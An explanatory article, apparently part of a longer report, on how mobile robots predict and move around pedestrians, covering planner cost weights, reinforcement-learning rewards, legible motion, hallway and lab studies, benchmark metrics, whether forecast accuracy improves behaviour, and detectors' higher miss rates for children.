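With a_g set to 1, the progress term is the sum of the squared distances left, measured once a second for three seconds. A robot that goes now has 2, 1 and 0 m left, which gives 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. One that waits has 3, 3 and 2 m left, which gives 9 + 9 + 4 = 22. The personal-space term is the square of the shortfall from 1.2 m at the closest moment, which is 0.8² = 0.64 for going and 0.3² = 0.09 for waiting. A third candidate would pass 10 cm into the cabinet to give her more room.

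| Candidate | Progress | Personal space | Obstacle | Total, a_d = 10 | Total, a_d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 5 | 0.64 | 0 | 11.4 | 30.6 |
| Wait 2 s, then go | 22 | 0.09 | 0 | 22.9 | 25.6 |
| Go now, clipping the cabinet | 5 | 0.49 | 1 | 9.9 + a_o | 24.6 + a_o |

The robot goes when a_d is 10 and waits when it is 40, with the switch at about 31. The obstacle weight has to be large, say 1,000, because without it the candidate with the lowest total in both columns is the one that drives into the cabinet.

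The woman is the same in both columns. Only the 1.2 m distance and the weight represent her preferences, and engineers generally tune weights by testing the robot until its behaviour looks right.

The effect of the weight also depends on how far away the goal is. If the goal were 10 m away instead of 3 m, the progress term would be 194 for going and 281 for waiting, because squaring makes each metre count for more when the goal is far off. The robot would then wait only if a_d were above about 158, so with a_d at 40, where it waited before, it would now go. The formula therefore makes a robot less likely to wait at the start of a trip than at the end. An engineer who notices this can avoid it by giving the robot nearby intermediate goals.

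The example also assumes that the woman keeps walking straight whatever the robot does. Some planners calculate her path and the robot's together, so the forecast can include her stepping aside. They rely on the cooperation assumption, which is that people will help avoid a collision.

### Learning what counts as considerate

Other robots use a learned policy, a trained network that picks a movement without comparing candidates one by one. Engineers train these policies in two main ways, which differ in where the standard for considerate movement comes from.

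In reinforcement learning, the policy controls a simulated robot among simulated people, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a reward whose main part also appears in several earlier systems. The robot gets 1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. If the gap d to the nearest person is less than 0.2 m, the robot loses (0.2 − d) × 0.25 ÷ 2 at each quarter-second step. Smaller terms reward progress and discourage fast turning.

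Under this formula, driving 10 cm from somebody for a whole second reduces the robot's reward by 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for arriving, while driving 21 cm from them carries no penalty. The Czech volunteers who walked up to a small humanoid stopped 48 cm away on average, so this robot can come much closer than most of them chose to without a discomfort penalty. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes a similar reward with the same 0.2 m threshold, and a common test measure that counts every approach within 0.5 m as discomfort. A robot that passed everyone at 30 cm would therefore receive no discomfort penalty in training, even though the test would count every pass as discomfort.

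*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a penalty that fades smoothly across Hall's intimate, personal, social and public zones, but the limits of Hall's figures still apply to the robot. *KinematicRL* (2026) explicitly calls distance a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort".

A robot's learned behavior depends as much on the simulated people it trains with as on the reward. In the proxemics work, 15 simulated people move around the robot, all following the same collision-avoidance algorithm. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) finds that when policies trained in simulation succeed on real robots, the success often depends on simplified crowd models.

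Imitation learning doesn't use a reward. The policy learns to reproduce recorded movements of pedestrians or of a robot steered by a person, so it can pick up habits that nobody has written down as rules. But recordings of pedestrians show how people treat one another, which may not be how they want a robot to treat them. Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* that errors also accumulate. A slightly wrong turn takes the robot to a position the recordings don't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Their method reduces this build-up of errors by training on whole trajectories instead of single steps.

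The two kinds of training can also be combined. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a simulator that replays the paths of pedestrians from online videos and lets a policy practise among them by reinforcement learning. The policy can make mistakes there and learn to recover, which copying alone doesn't allow. The replayed pedestrians never react to the robot, yet policies trained among them did better, including on a real robot, than policies trained among simulated people who did react, possibly because the robot has to do all the avoiding when pedestrians never step aside.

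*SocialNav* (2025) presents a large model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The model kept to designated walkways, while a comparison system often took shorter routes through restricted areas. A penalty for getting too close to people can't produce this kind of consideration, because a robot can cut across a flower bed when nobody is nearby.

When a robot passes people too closely, the fix depends on its control method. With model predictive control, an engineer can raise a_d and retest the robot the same afternoon. A reinforcement learning policy must be retrained with a new reward. An imitation policy needs different recordings, and it may be hard to tell which of the old ones caused the behavior.

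### Movement that people can read

While the robot predicts the woman's movements, she is also predicting the robot's, and if she guesses wrong she may step into its path. The robot can move in ways that are easier for her to predict.

Roboticists call movement legible if an onlooker can tell early, and with confidence, what the robot intends. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into a score. They assume that the onlooker reasons about detours much as the robot did for the person crossing the square. At each moment t this gives a probability for the robot's true goal, g*, based on the path ξ up to then. The score is a weighted average over the whole movement:

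legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | ξ up to t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) shrinks with time, so an early correct guess counts for more than a late one. For example, if the weights at three moments are 3, 2 and 1, a direct path on which the true goal has probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60. A path that swings out early and raises those probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 scores 0.86.

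Predictable movement is what an onlooker would expect if she already knew the robot's goal, usually the most efficient path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a robot reaching for one of two targets that sit side by side. A straight reach is predictable but ambiguous, and bending away from the wrong target early makes the goal clearer at some loss of efficiency.

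Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched a dot, a robot or a human reach for one of two objects. Those who saw the legible motion tended to identify the target sooner, but the effect was small.

The researchers found a flaw in their score. When there are two possible goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further, even after an onlooker has concluded that the robot is broken or has some other goal. They therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. They also had trouble establishing what people expect. When they asked five people how their two-armed robot would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

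### Which intention should a robot show in a hallway?

In most of this research, people sat and watched. Goyal and colleagues instead had each of 45 people walk back and forth in a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, placing stickers on a board, while a robot drove the other way. They compared five versions of one controller. The first added nothing to make the robot legible, and the second signalled its destination. The third signalled the side on which it would pass, chosen at random beforehand, while the fourth picked the side the person seemed less likely to take. The fifth, called social momentum, reinforced the passing side that was already emerging from the movements of both the person and the robot.

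| What the robot signals | Competence rating (1–9) | Clear passing gap settled, seconds before closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, by social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Side, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing extra | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

Pedestrians want to know which side of the hallway the robot will leave free. Signalling its destination was useless because everyone could already see that it was going to the other end. The clearest way to signal that destination was to drive straight there, and participants complained that the robot that did this ignored where they were.

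Choosing the side at random separates the effect of clear signalling from that of good manners. In 69% of all encounters, the person and the robot passed on the same, customary side. The robot with a random side followed that custom only about half the time, yet it settled encounters nearly a second earlier than the robot that signalled nothing. But people did not rate it as more competent. They seem to have wanted a robot that both signalled clearly and responded to them.

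The timing measure records when the person and the robot were first on course to stay at least 0.8 m apart, centre to centre, until they passed. A robot that swerves early helps bring this about even if the person has understood nothing, so the measure is not direct evidence that people understood the robot. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly among the five versions. The robot also moved at only 0.33 m/s, and in every version people did at least three quarters of the avoiding.

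Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11. Legible movement seems to have helped them about as much as it helped attentive people, though Goyal and colleagues had expected it to help them more. The gap settled 2.35 s ahead with social momentum and 0.81 s ahead with no signal, and people walked more smoothly beside the social-momentum robot. But their ratings of the robots no longer differed. If that holds outside the laboratory, a questionnaire may miss a benefit that shows up in how people walk. Nearly all the participants were young adults from a university, and each met the robot alone.

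### The left-right dance

The reciprocal dance also happens between two people who meet head on and keep stepping to the same side. It is hard to study because it rarely turns up in recordings, and one researcher who tried to provoke it in a laboratory failed. Siebinga (2024) simulated it instead in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*. Each simulated walker plans its movement for the next 7 s and uses the other's position and heading to estimate where the other will go. If the plan then carries too high a risk of collision, the walker changes it. Each takes about half a second to register a change in the other's movement, which is long enough for both to commit to the same side.

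Siebinga ran 100 encounters for each of five set-ups and counted a dance when both walkers switched sides at least twice. There were 6 dances when two identical walkers met exactly head on, and none when each started 10 cm to one side of the centre line or when one was more cautious than the other. There were 3 when both expected by custom to pass on the same side. When their expectations conflicted, there were 26 dances and 25 collisions, though real people would have spoken or waved each other past by then.

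The results suggest that a robot could prevent the dance by choosing a side early. In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, Siebinga and Abbink (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two robots against the simulated walker, and compared them with a robot driven by social forces, in 200 encounters each. None of the 600 encounters ended in a collision. The social-force robot kept to the middle of the pavement until the walker was close, and nearly always raised the walker's estimate of risk enough that the walker had to change its plan. The first trained robot chose a side as early as it could, which lowered the risk.

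The second robot also lost reward whenever the walker's estimate of risk rose. It stayed in the centre until the walker was near enough to respond to its heading, then visibly turned away, so the walker hardly had to steer.

That robot learned what would reassure a pedestrian according to Siebinga's model, in which heading is a strong cue because Siebinga wrote it that way. Nobody has yet checked the model against real pedestrians, and no people took part in the training or the test. Both trained robots also swerved a little before the walker came into range, which a real pedestrian might find odd. The early choice of a side is more believable because it matches what happened in the hallway.

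### When caution looks like hesitation

*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a robot predicts their movement. The robot steered by the social-force model. In the basic version, the force pushing the robot away from a person depended on the distance between them. In another, it depended on time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which the two are closing. Each version also had a predictive form that averaged the force over the next 2 s, assuming that the robot and the person kept their current velocities.

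Ten men, mostly in their early twenties, each walked towards the robot 20 times in a hall 3.2 m wide. Prediction barely changed the safety measures, and none of the ratings for comfort, smoothness, distance or speed differed significantly. This was a limited test of prediction, because each trial had only one pedestrian, the forecast was a straight line, and the researchers had tuned the settings for the versions without prediction.

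Using time to collision made a much larger difference. Robots that used it slowed earlier and left more time to spare, but they also nearly stopped just before reaching the person. Some participants took this for hesitation and reported more discomfort.

The near-halt follows from the formulas. The push is exp(−(t − 2.5) ÷ 0.2), where t is the time to collision in seconds, and the robot's target speed, ignoring walls, is 2 × exp(−push ÷ 140) m/s. The target speed is 1.8 m/s when t is 2 s, 0.7 m/s at 1.5 s, and 0.05 m/s at 1.25 s. The robot therefore goes from almost full speed to almost none as the time to collision falls by 0.75 s, while the person in front of it is trying to predict what it will do next.

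Even so, the time-to-collision robot without prediction had the highest median comfort rating, 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for each of the other three robots. The distributions overlapped heavily, so the ratings don't show that people liked the near-halt, but they do show that not everyone hated it.

A robot might try to predict how competent its movements will look to people. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used 2,964 eight-second samples from 60 people who had followed a robot through a virtual-reality warehouse and rated its competence. Their model predicted whether a rating would be high or low from the robot's turning and its progress towards the goal, with an F1 score of 0.78. When it predicted a low rating, it searched for the smallest change to the movement likely to make the rating high. Online viewers rated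 the original movements 1.96 out of 5 on average and the altered ones 3.59.

The model has no information about walls or other pedestrians, and one of the 20 altered movements sent the robot towards a wall. It mostly learned that robots look competent when they head for their goal. A robot that waits beside the cabinet for the woman to come through makes no progress, so the model could easily rate it as incompetent. Viewers also watched from above, and the people in the video moved exactly as before, so nobody had to react to the robot's altered movements.

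### Is stopping always the safe choice?

A stationary robot can't drive into anybody, and if someone bumps into it, the impact is weaker than if it were moving. People can also choose their own way around it. Stopping doesn't require the robot to guess people's destinations or preferences correctly, so it is an attractive option when those guesses are poor.

A moving robot can't stop at once, and somebody walking close behind it may not expect it to brake. If it stops in a doorway or at the narrowest point of a corridor, it blocks the way. In a crowd, it may never find a gap it classifies as safe enough to start moving again, which is known as the freezing robot problem. A person who meets a stopped robot also can't tell whether it is giving way, has broken down or is about to set off. If the person waits to find out while the robot waits for them to pass, both remain stuck.

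In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) compared a robot stopping to let a person pass with the robot continuing to move. They first watched 54 pairs of people pass each other in the narrow aisles of a mock shop. In 99 of the 108 individual passes, the person stepped aside, kept walking and turned their body. The researchers then had 23 people in Japan shop in a 95 cm wide aisle with a 54 cm wide robot. The robot always moved aside first, then either stopped until the person had passed or kept going slowly along the shelves. It also either turned its body towards the person or didn't.

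People rated the moving robot as warmer, though the difference was only just significant, and they did not like it any better. Turning its body improved both ratings, although the robot was nearly round and turning freed hardly any space. In interviews, some people appreciated the robot that stopped without turning because it let them pick up their goods, and others called it an obstacle. Some thought the robot that kept moving was in a hurry.

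The one direct comparison gives no clear reason to prefer either, and it tested only a polite stop, in which the robot had already made room. People would probably have liked a sudden halt in the middle of the aisle less. Where and how early the robot stops seems to matter more than whether it stops. In the narrowed corridor, a robot that stops a metre before the cabinet leaves the woman 0.9 m of clearance, while one that stops beside it leaves her 0.4 m. To choose the roomier spot, the robot has to predict that she is coming through.

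## Does better prediction make a robot move better among people?

In a study with 80 people, Stratton and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts of human movement made the team of robot and people no more productive, and the people no more comfortable. Most research on prediction assumes that better forecasts make a better robot, because a robot that foresees someone coming through a corridor can stop where there is still room. Researchers improve their predictors on recordings of pedestrians and leave the robot for later. The study's result is less surprising than it seems, because the usual measure of accuracy leaves out much of the information a robot needs.

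### Two forecasts with the same error

The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between where a forecast puts a person and where the person turns out to be:

ADE = (1 ÷ T) × Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖

Here s_t is the predicted position at step t, s*_t is the real one, the bars stand for the distance between them, and the sum runs over all T steps of the forecast.

Suppose the woman is walking down the middle of a wide hall at 1.5 m/s. One forecast has the right direction but a speed of 1 m/s. Another has the right speed but a direction 19 degrees to her left.

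| Time | Where she is | Forecast with the wrong speed | Forecast with the wrong direction | Error of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.5 m ahead | 1.0 m ahead | 1.42 m ahead, 0.49 m left | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 3.0 m ahead | 2.0 m ahead | 2.83 m ahead, 0.99 m left | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | 4.5 m ahead | 3.0 m ahead | 4.25 m ahead, 1.48 m left | 1.5 m |

Both forecasts have an ADE of exactly 1 m.

A robot comes toward her at 1 m/s, starting 7.5 m ahead on a line 1.2 m to her left, so the two will be level after 3 s. With the first forecast, the robot predicts that they will meet about three quarters of a second later than they really will, but still 1.2 m apart. It drives on, and they pass without trouble. With the second forecast, it predicts that she will be in its lane, heading for the wall. The middle of the hall seems free, so the robot steers there, straight into her path.

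If the robot were crossing the hall in front of her, mispredicting her speed would be dangerous too. The robot would expect to cross her path with 1.5 m to spare, but they would both reach the same point at the same time.

Many benchmarks allow a predictor twenty paths for each person and score only the one closest to the path the person actually took. These scores don't reflect the difficulty a robot faces in having to act before anyone knows which of the twenty was right.

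### Recordings without a robot

Researchers often calculate ADE on ETH and UCY, two datasets of pedestrian tracks recorded by overhead cameras in public places. None of the scenes includes a robot, so a predictor that does well on them has learned how people walk around one another, which may not be how they walk around an unfamiliar robot.

Francis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study robots using recordings of robots, and some have made such recordings. The SCAND dataset contains 522 minutes of two robots driving on and around a university campus, with four people taking turns at the controls. SACSoN contains 75 hours of a robot vacuum cleaner's base driving itself indoors, including more than 4,000 encounters with people. Both datasets show how people react to a robot, but only to these robots and the way they drove in the recordings.

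A recording of any kind also leaves out the effect of the forecast itself. The woman's recorded path stays the same whatever the predictor outputs, but a real robot acts on the forecast, and its movement affects hers. If the robot predicts that she will stop, it may drive on into her path, and then she has to stop. The forecast is accurate, with a low ADE, only because the robot blocked her way.

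### Pedestrians who cannot react

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) places a simulated robot among pedestrians from the ETH and UCY recordings. The simulator has 33 episodes of up to a minute each, with an average of 44 pedestrians, and replays everyone's path at its original speed. It measures how close the robot comes to people, how near it is to colliding with them, and how direct, smooth and energy-efficient its path is. The crowd moves as real people did, and every robot meets the same crowd, which is impossible in an experiment on a real street.

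But the replayed pedestrians don't react to the robot. If it hits one, the simulator counts a collision and the pedestrian walks on. Biswas and colleagues defend this by assuming that people prefer their recorded paths, so a considerate robot should never make anyone leave theirs.

This standard is reasonable in an open square but poor in a tight space. People in the mock shop turned or stepped aside, but a replayed pedestrian never does so to make room, so a robot that leaves him a fair share of the gap is still recorded as colliding with him. Stopping may not prevent the collision, because he will also walk into a stationary robot. In other ways the test is too lenient. When a robot blocks a doorway, the simulator records collisions, but no queue forms, so it can't show how many people the robot would have delayed.

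The errors also build up over an episode. Francis and colleagues point out that replayed movement stops being realistic once the robot does something that wasn't in the recording. If a man would have stepped aside for the robot after five seconds, then after ten he would no longer be where the recording puts him, and neither would the people who would have made way for him.

Testing a robot against replayed recordings of people generally favours robots that treat people as moving obstacles and do all the avoiding themselves. It also can't reproduce the situation where a person and a robot repeatedly sidestep in the same direction and block each other.

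The alternative is to simulate people who react. *HuNavSim* (2023) describes a simulator in which some people ignore the robot while others are surprised, curious, frightened or aggressive, and researchers can choose from a long list of measures. Simulated people are also practical. According to *NavIsaacLab* (2026), researchers can rearrange the surroundings, don't have to label anything by hand, and put nobody at risk.

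However, someone has to program how the simulated people react. If frightened people in the simulator always back away, a robot that relies on this will do well there but may do badly in a real hospital. Biswas and colleagues call this the fundamental problem with simulated crowds, since the simulator replaces human behaviour with a model of it. The problem is worst when the robot predicts the simulated people with the same equations that move them, because its predictions are then automatically right.

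### What the current scores measure

Newer benchmarks have photorealistic scenes, but they still measure consideration in simple ways. *SONG* (2026) uses personal space compliance, the share of time steps in which the robot is at least 0.5 m from the nearest person. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with a track for social navigation, uses the same half metre and ranks entries by

Total = 0.4 × success + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × compliance

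Success is the share of trips that end at the goal. Path efficiency for each successful trip is the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the robot drove, and it is zero for a failed trip. A robot that completes ten more trips in every hundred, all by the shortest route, raises its score by 0.07. It could also spend an extra fifth of its time within half a metre of people, which lowers its score by 0.06, and still move up the ranking. The organisers' baseline system reached its goal in 54% of episodes.

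*RANGER* (2026) tests a navigation system on DynBench, a set of three simulated environments with moving pedestrians. The system reached its goal in 63.3% of episodes and had a pedestrian collision rate of 14.7%, both the best averages among the systems compared.

Scores are higher on the SocNav benchmark, which *SocialNav* introduced. A simulated four-legged robot must reach points 20 m or 100 m away in nine scenes, including parks, streets and offices. Older systems reached 41% to 48% of their goals, while SocialNav reached 86.1%. *ABot-N0* (2026) raised this to 88.3%, with a "distance compliance" of 85.1%.

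Distance compliance is the share of the route that the robot drives on pavements and other permitted ground, as opposed to lawns or roadways. It does not measure how far the robot stays from people. Simulated people appear at random in the scenes, but a robot could force all of them off the pavement and still score perfectly.

A success rate is also a poor measure of prediction, because a robot may fail by getting lost or running out of time as well as by misjudging a pedestrian.

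### Understanding a scene and acting on it

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested understanding separately from driving. They took 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each 2.5 s long, and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving, and whether they and the robot were affecting each other. Several vision-language models and at least five people answered the questions for each scene. The score is the probability that an answer matches a randomly chosen person's.

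| Source of the answers | All questions | Questions about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 |

These models are old, and current ones may well do better, but the top row will not change. Even the most popular answer matches only about three people in four, so for many of these questions people don't share a view that a robot could get right. The hand-written rules used only the pedestrians' tracked positions and still beat every model.

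In one further test, a better grasp of the scene seemed to lead to better driving. When Munje and colleagues gave the models extra information about a scene, the models picked points for the robot to steer towards that were closer to the ones human operators had picked.

Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, found a weaker link between prediction and action. They trained small models on pictures from a robot's viewpoint, with written descriptions of who was there, what those people would do next, and what the robot should do. Training brought the models' descriptions and predictions much closer to the human-written ones, but did little to improve their choice of action. The tests were small. On one set of 60 pictures, GPT-4o chose the labelled action 55% of the time without special instructions and 63% with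 the best ones, a difference of five pictures.

Some of the actions marked wrong may also have been good ones, because a model can predict people correctly and choose a sensible action that the test doesn't accept. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAction-SocialNav*, point out that stopping and going round can be equally acceptable, and that a test with one correct answer penalises whichever the annotator didn't choose. They instead labelled each scene with a ranked set of acceptable actions. Their own model's first choice was in the set in 76% of 79 test scenes.

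### What a good test would include

Francis and colleagues regard ratings from people who have just encountered the robot as the gold standard, but collecting them is slow and expensive, and a badly designed questionnaire can give misleading results. They recommend using computed measures in simulation to reject bad controllers, then testing the rest on people with questionnaires that researchers have checked for reliability. Researchers should state settings such as the half-metre threshold and report the spread of results as well as the average, since an average can hide one frightening encounter. As a rule of thumb, they suggest running at least 30 trials with a real robot.

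Few benchmarks came close to this when the guidelines appeared. Of the nine in the review, only one based its evaluation entirely on human data, and it was a protocol for setting up experiments by hand.

Developers who test a robot on themselves can overestimate how safe it is as well as how polite it is. Some of the researchers behind the guidelines had seen robots operate for a long time among their developers without a collision, then collide with visitors. The researchers concluded that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

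*RESONATE* (2026) describes a test closer to the recommendations, with a real robot, eight controller set-ups, eight kinds of encounter and 320 runs. The controllers' ranking changed with the kind of encounter. The most reliable overall was a conventional planner that added a penalty for coming near people. ORCA, a method that expects both parties to help avoid a collision, and a version of the planner that used social forces seemed safest by distance and by human ratings, but they often failed at a narrow turn. Human ratings only partly matched the computed measures. Each combination of controller and encounter had an average of five runs, so the exact rankings may not hold up, but it would be harder to attribute the mismatch between human ratings and computed measures to the small number of runs.

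### Five predictors, one controller

None of these tests isolates the effect of prediction. Stratton and colleagues isolated it by running five predictors in the same controller, with the same cost function and weights, so that the predictor was the only thing they changed on purpose.

In each session, two people and a robot shared a 3.5 m by 3.5 m area with six small tables around the edge. The people built towers from coloured blocks, which they fetched from piles on opposite sides, so they kept crossing paths with each other and the robot. The robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. Each person did five trials of about three and a half minutes, one with each predictor, and filled in a questionnaire after each trial.

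Forty of the 80 people took part at the University of Michigan with Stretch, a slim robot weighing 24.5 kg. The other 40 took part at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, with a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg.

| Predictor | What it assumes about people | ADE, Michigan | ADE, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The robot takes no account of them | – | – |
| Static | They stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
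| Constant velocity | They keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | They move like people in recorded tracks | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | They share the avoiding with the robot | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The simplest forecast of movement, a straight line, had the smallest error at both sites.

Smaller errors did not bring the expected benefits. When ADE was lower, people reached fewer goals per second, and the average of the human and robot rates was also lower. ADE was not significantly related to people's reported discomfort or workload. People did move more smoothly when ADE was lower, and their paths were more direct in Michigan but less direct in Toulouse.

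The robot that ignored people beat both cooperative predictors, the transformer and CoHAN, on team productivity. It caused more discomfort than the transformer and about as much as CoHAN. Yet people moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and some wrote that it seemed more predictable.

Its productivity needs careful interpretation because the team score counts a table the robot visits as much as one a person reaches. A robot can therefore score by driving straight to its own goals while people make room for it. There were signs that the robot's gains came at people's expense. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took a less direct route, and in Toulouse, people felt more discomfort when the robot drove faster and more directly.

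To find out why ADE was so uninformative, Stratton and colleagues grouped forecasts with nearly equal ADE into bands 5 cm wide. Within a band, the forecasts still differed widely in their errors about people's speed and the directness of their paths. In the hall example, a robot that underestimated someone's speed could try to pass in front of them without enough time and block their way.

### Who made room for whom

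The cooperative predictors had their own problem, because people cooperated less than expected. The researchers measured cooperation with a score called responsibility, which is positive when a person's movement helps avoid a coming collision, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the collision more direct.

| Site | Robot's responsibility towards people | People's responsibility towards the robot |
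|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites the robot did more of the avoiding than the people. In Michigan, people on average moved slightly towards a collision. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place a block, and it sometimes got stuck near a table that somebody needed. CoHAN plans as though the robot and the person will share the avoiding equally, and its prediction error was 0.56 m larger in Michigan than in Toulouse. For the other three predictors, the difference was 0.11 to 0.22 m.

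In the hallway experiment with stickers, people did at least three quarters of the avoiding around a similarly slow robot. The two studies measured avoidance differently, and their tasks may explain much of the remaining difference in results. Moving over barely hinders someone walking down a hallway, but someone who has to put a block on the table where the robot is standing can't finish without approaching it. The score may count this ordinary work as a lack of cooperation.

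### How far the result reaches

The participants were 18 to 39 years old, and most had some experience with robots. The two sites differed in the robot, the country and the participants' ages, so it is unclear which of these made people in Toulouse more cooperative. Stratton and colleagues suspect it was the robot's size.

The predictors also had not been adapted to a small room full of tables. The transformer had been trained on one of the ETH/UCY scenes, and the robot used only one path from its most likely forecast. Another difference between the conditions was the controller's update rate, which was 50 times a second with the simple predictors, 20 with the transformer and 8 with CoHAN, though pilot tests suggested that 8 was enough.

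The experiment's most important limitation is probably the robot's top speed of 0.3 m/s. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the corridor robot, it could stop within 14 cm instead of 1.6 m. A robot that can stop so quickly can be wrong about where people will be in three seconds without much risk. The experiment therefore tested prediction where a robot needs it least, and the result may not apply to a delivery robot moving at walking pace, let alone a car.

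Some prediction was still better than none in certain respects. People felt less discomfort with the transformer than with the robot that ignored them, and they moved more smoothly around it than around the robots with static or straight-line forecasts. CoHAN achieved higher team productivity than the static predictor, which made the robot slow and roundabout because the robot planned its path as if people would never move. The study is evidence against the narrower idea that reducing the ADE by a few centimetres will improve the robot.

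Doorways provide further evidence that anticipating people helps a robot move among them. When Alyassi and colleagues compared navigation methods in simulated crowds, many learned methods outperformed hand-designed ones at getting through doorways, where a robot has to coordinate with people coming the other way. End-to-end networks were among the strongest, though they have no ADE because they don't output predicted paths. They may have learned to anticipate people in ways that help them get through doorways, but they could also have learned patterns specific to the simulator.

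## Why do predictions fail for children?

The volunteers in the robot experiments described so far were mostly young adults. Forecasts for children go wrong for several reasons: detection software misses children more often than adults, the training data contain few of them, they move and judge traffic differently, and they sometimes want something that the human model leaves out, such as finding out what a robot does when they kick it. A robot also can't make a forecast for a child it can't see, such as one hidden behind a car. Most of the measurements come from research on driverless cars, but the best evidence about children's aims comes from a robot in a shopping mall.

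### Children the camera misses

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how often eight pedestrian detectors missed people in street photographs. They labelled 20,115 people as adults or children, all of them at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. A person counted as missed unless the box drawn by the detector largely overlapped the correct one.

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
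|---|---|---|
| All eight detectors, average | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| By day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| At night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, which missed the fewest children | 5.2% | 26.1% |

On average, the share of children missed was 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. This gap is smaller than the gap in either day or night pictures alone because a larger share of the adults than of the children were in night pictures, where detectors miss more people. Better detectors did not close the gap. Faster R-CNN missed only one adult in twenty but a quarter of the children. The four detectors designed for pedestrians had narrower gaps, of 13 to 17 points, but they missed at least a third of the adults.

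Li and colleagues suggest that body size is a likely cause, because detectors have trouble with small figures. A child 1.1 m tall who is 20 m away looks as tall in the picture as a 1.75 m adult who is 32 m away. If a detector needs a figure to be at least that tall in the picture, a car travelling at 30 km/h will detect the child 1.4 s later than it would the adult. Children's different proportions and postures may also contribute. A newer fairness test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), examined posture and partly hidden bodies, and checked whether the differences it found remained among people of similar size in the picture. The same check on children would show how much of the age gap is due to size.

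A car takes many pictures a second, so it can miss a child in one and find the child in the next. But the misses are not independent, because a child who is hard to detect in dim light is still in dim light a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, a detector that overlooks 44% of children would overlook the same child in ten pictures in a row only about three times in 10,000. Driverless cars usually carry laser scanners as well. The test therefore shows that these eight camera detectors, the newest from 2021, were worse at finding children, but it doesn't measure how often a car using all its sensors and many pictures fails to notice one.

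### Too few children to learn from

Only 591 (about 3%) of the 20,115 people that Li and colleagues labelled were children. The share is even smaller in the recordings used for trajectory prediction. *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems* (Xu and Wang, 2025) reports that children made up 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE, a set of dashcam videos from Toronto, and 1.4% in TITAN, a similar set from Tokyo. Xu and Wang suggest that children are at school when researchers film, and that labellers may mark a distant figure as an adult when unsure.

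Xu and Wang ran two predictors, BiTraP and SGNet, on these datasets and on a third, JAAD, filmed mostly in Ukraine. Each predictor received half a second of a pedestrian's movement and forecast the next 1.5 seconds. Xu and Wang scored the forecasts by the mean squared error in the position of the box around the person. The version of BiTraP that predicts a single path had a higher error for children than for adults, by 23% on JAAD, 217% on PIE and 25% on TITAN. SGNet's error was 254% higher for children on PIE. Squaring exaggerates these differences, and a squared error that is 217% higher corresponds to a distance only about 1.8 times as large.

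There were exceptions. SGNet did worst with older people on TITAN. A version of BiTraP that predicts twenty paths and is scored on the closest one did worst with adults on JAAD.

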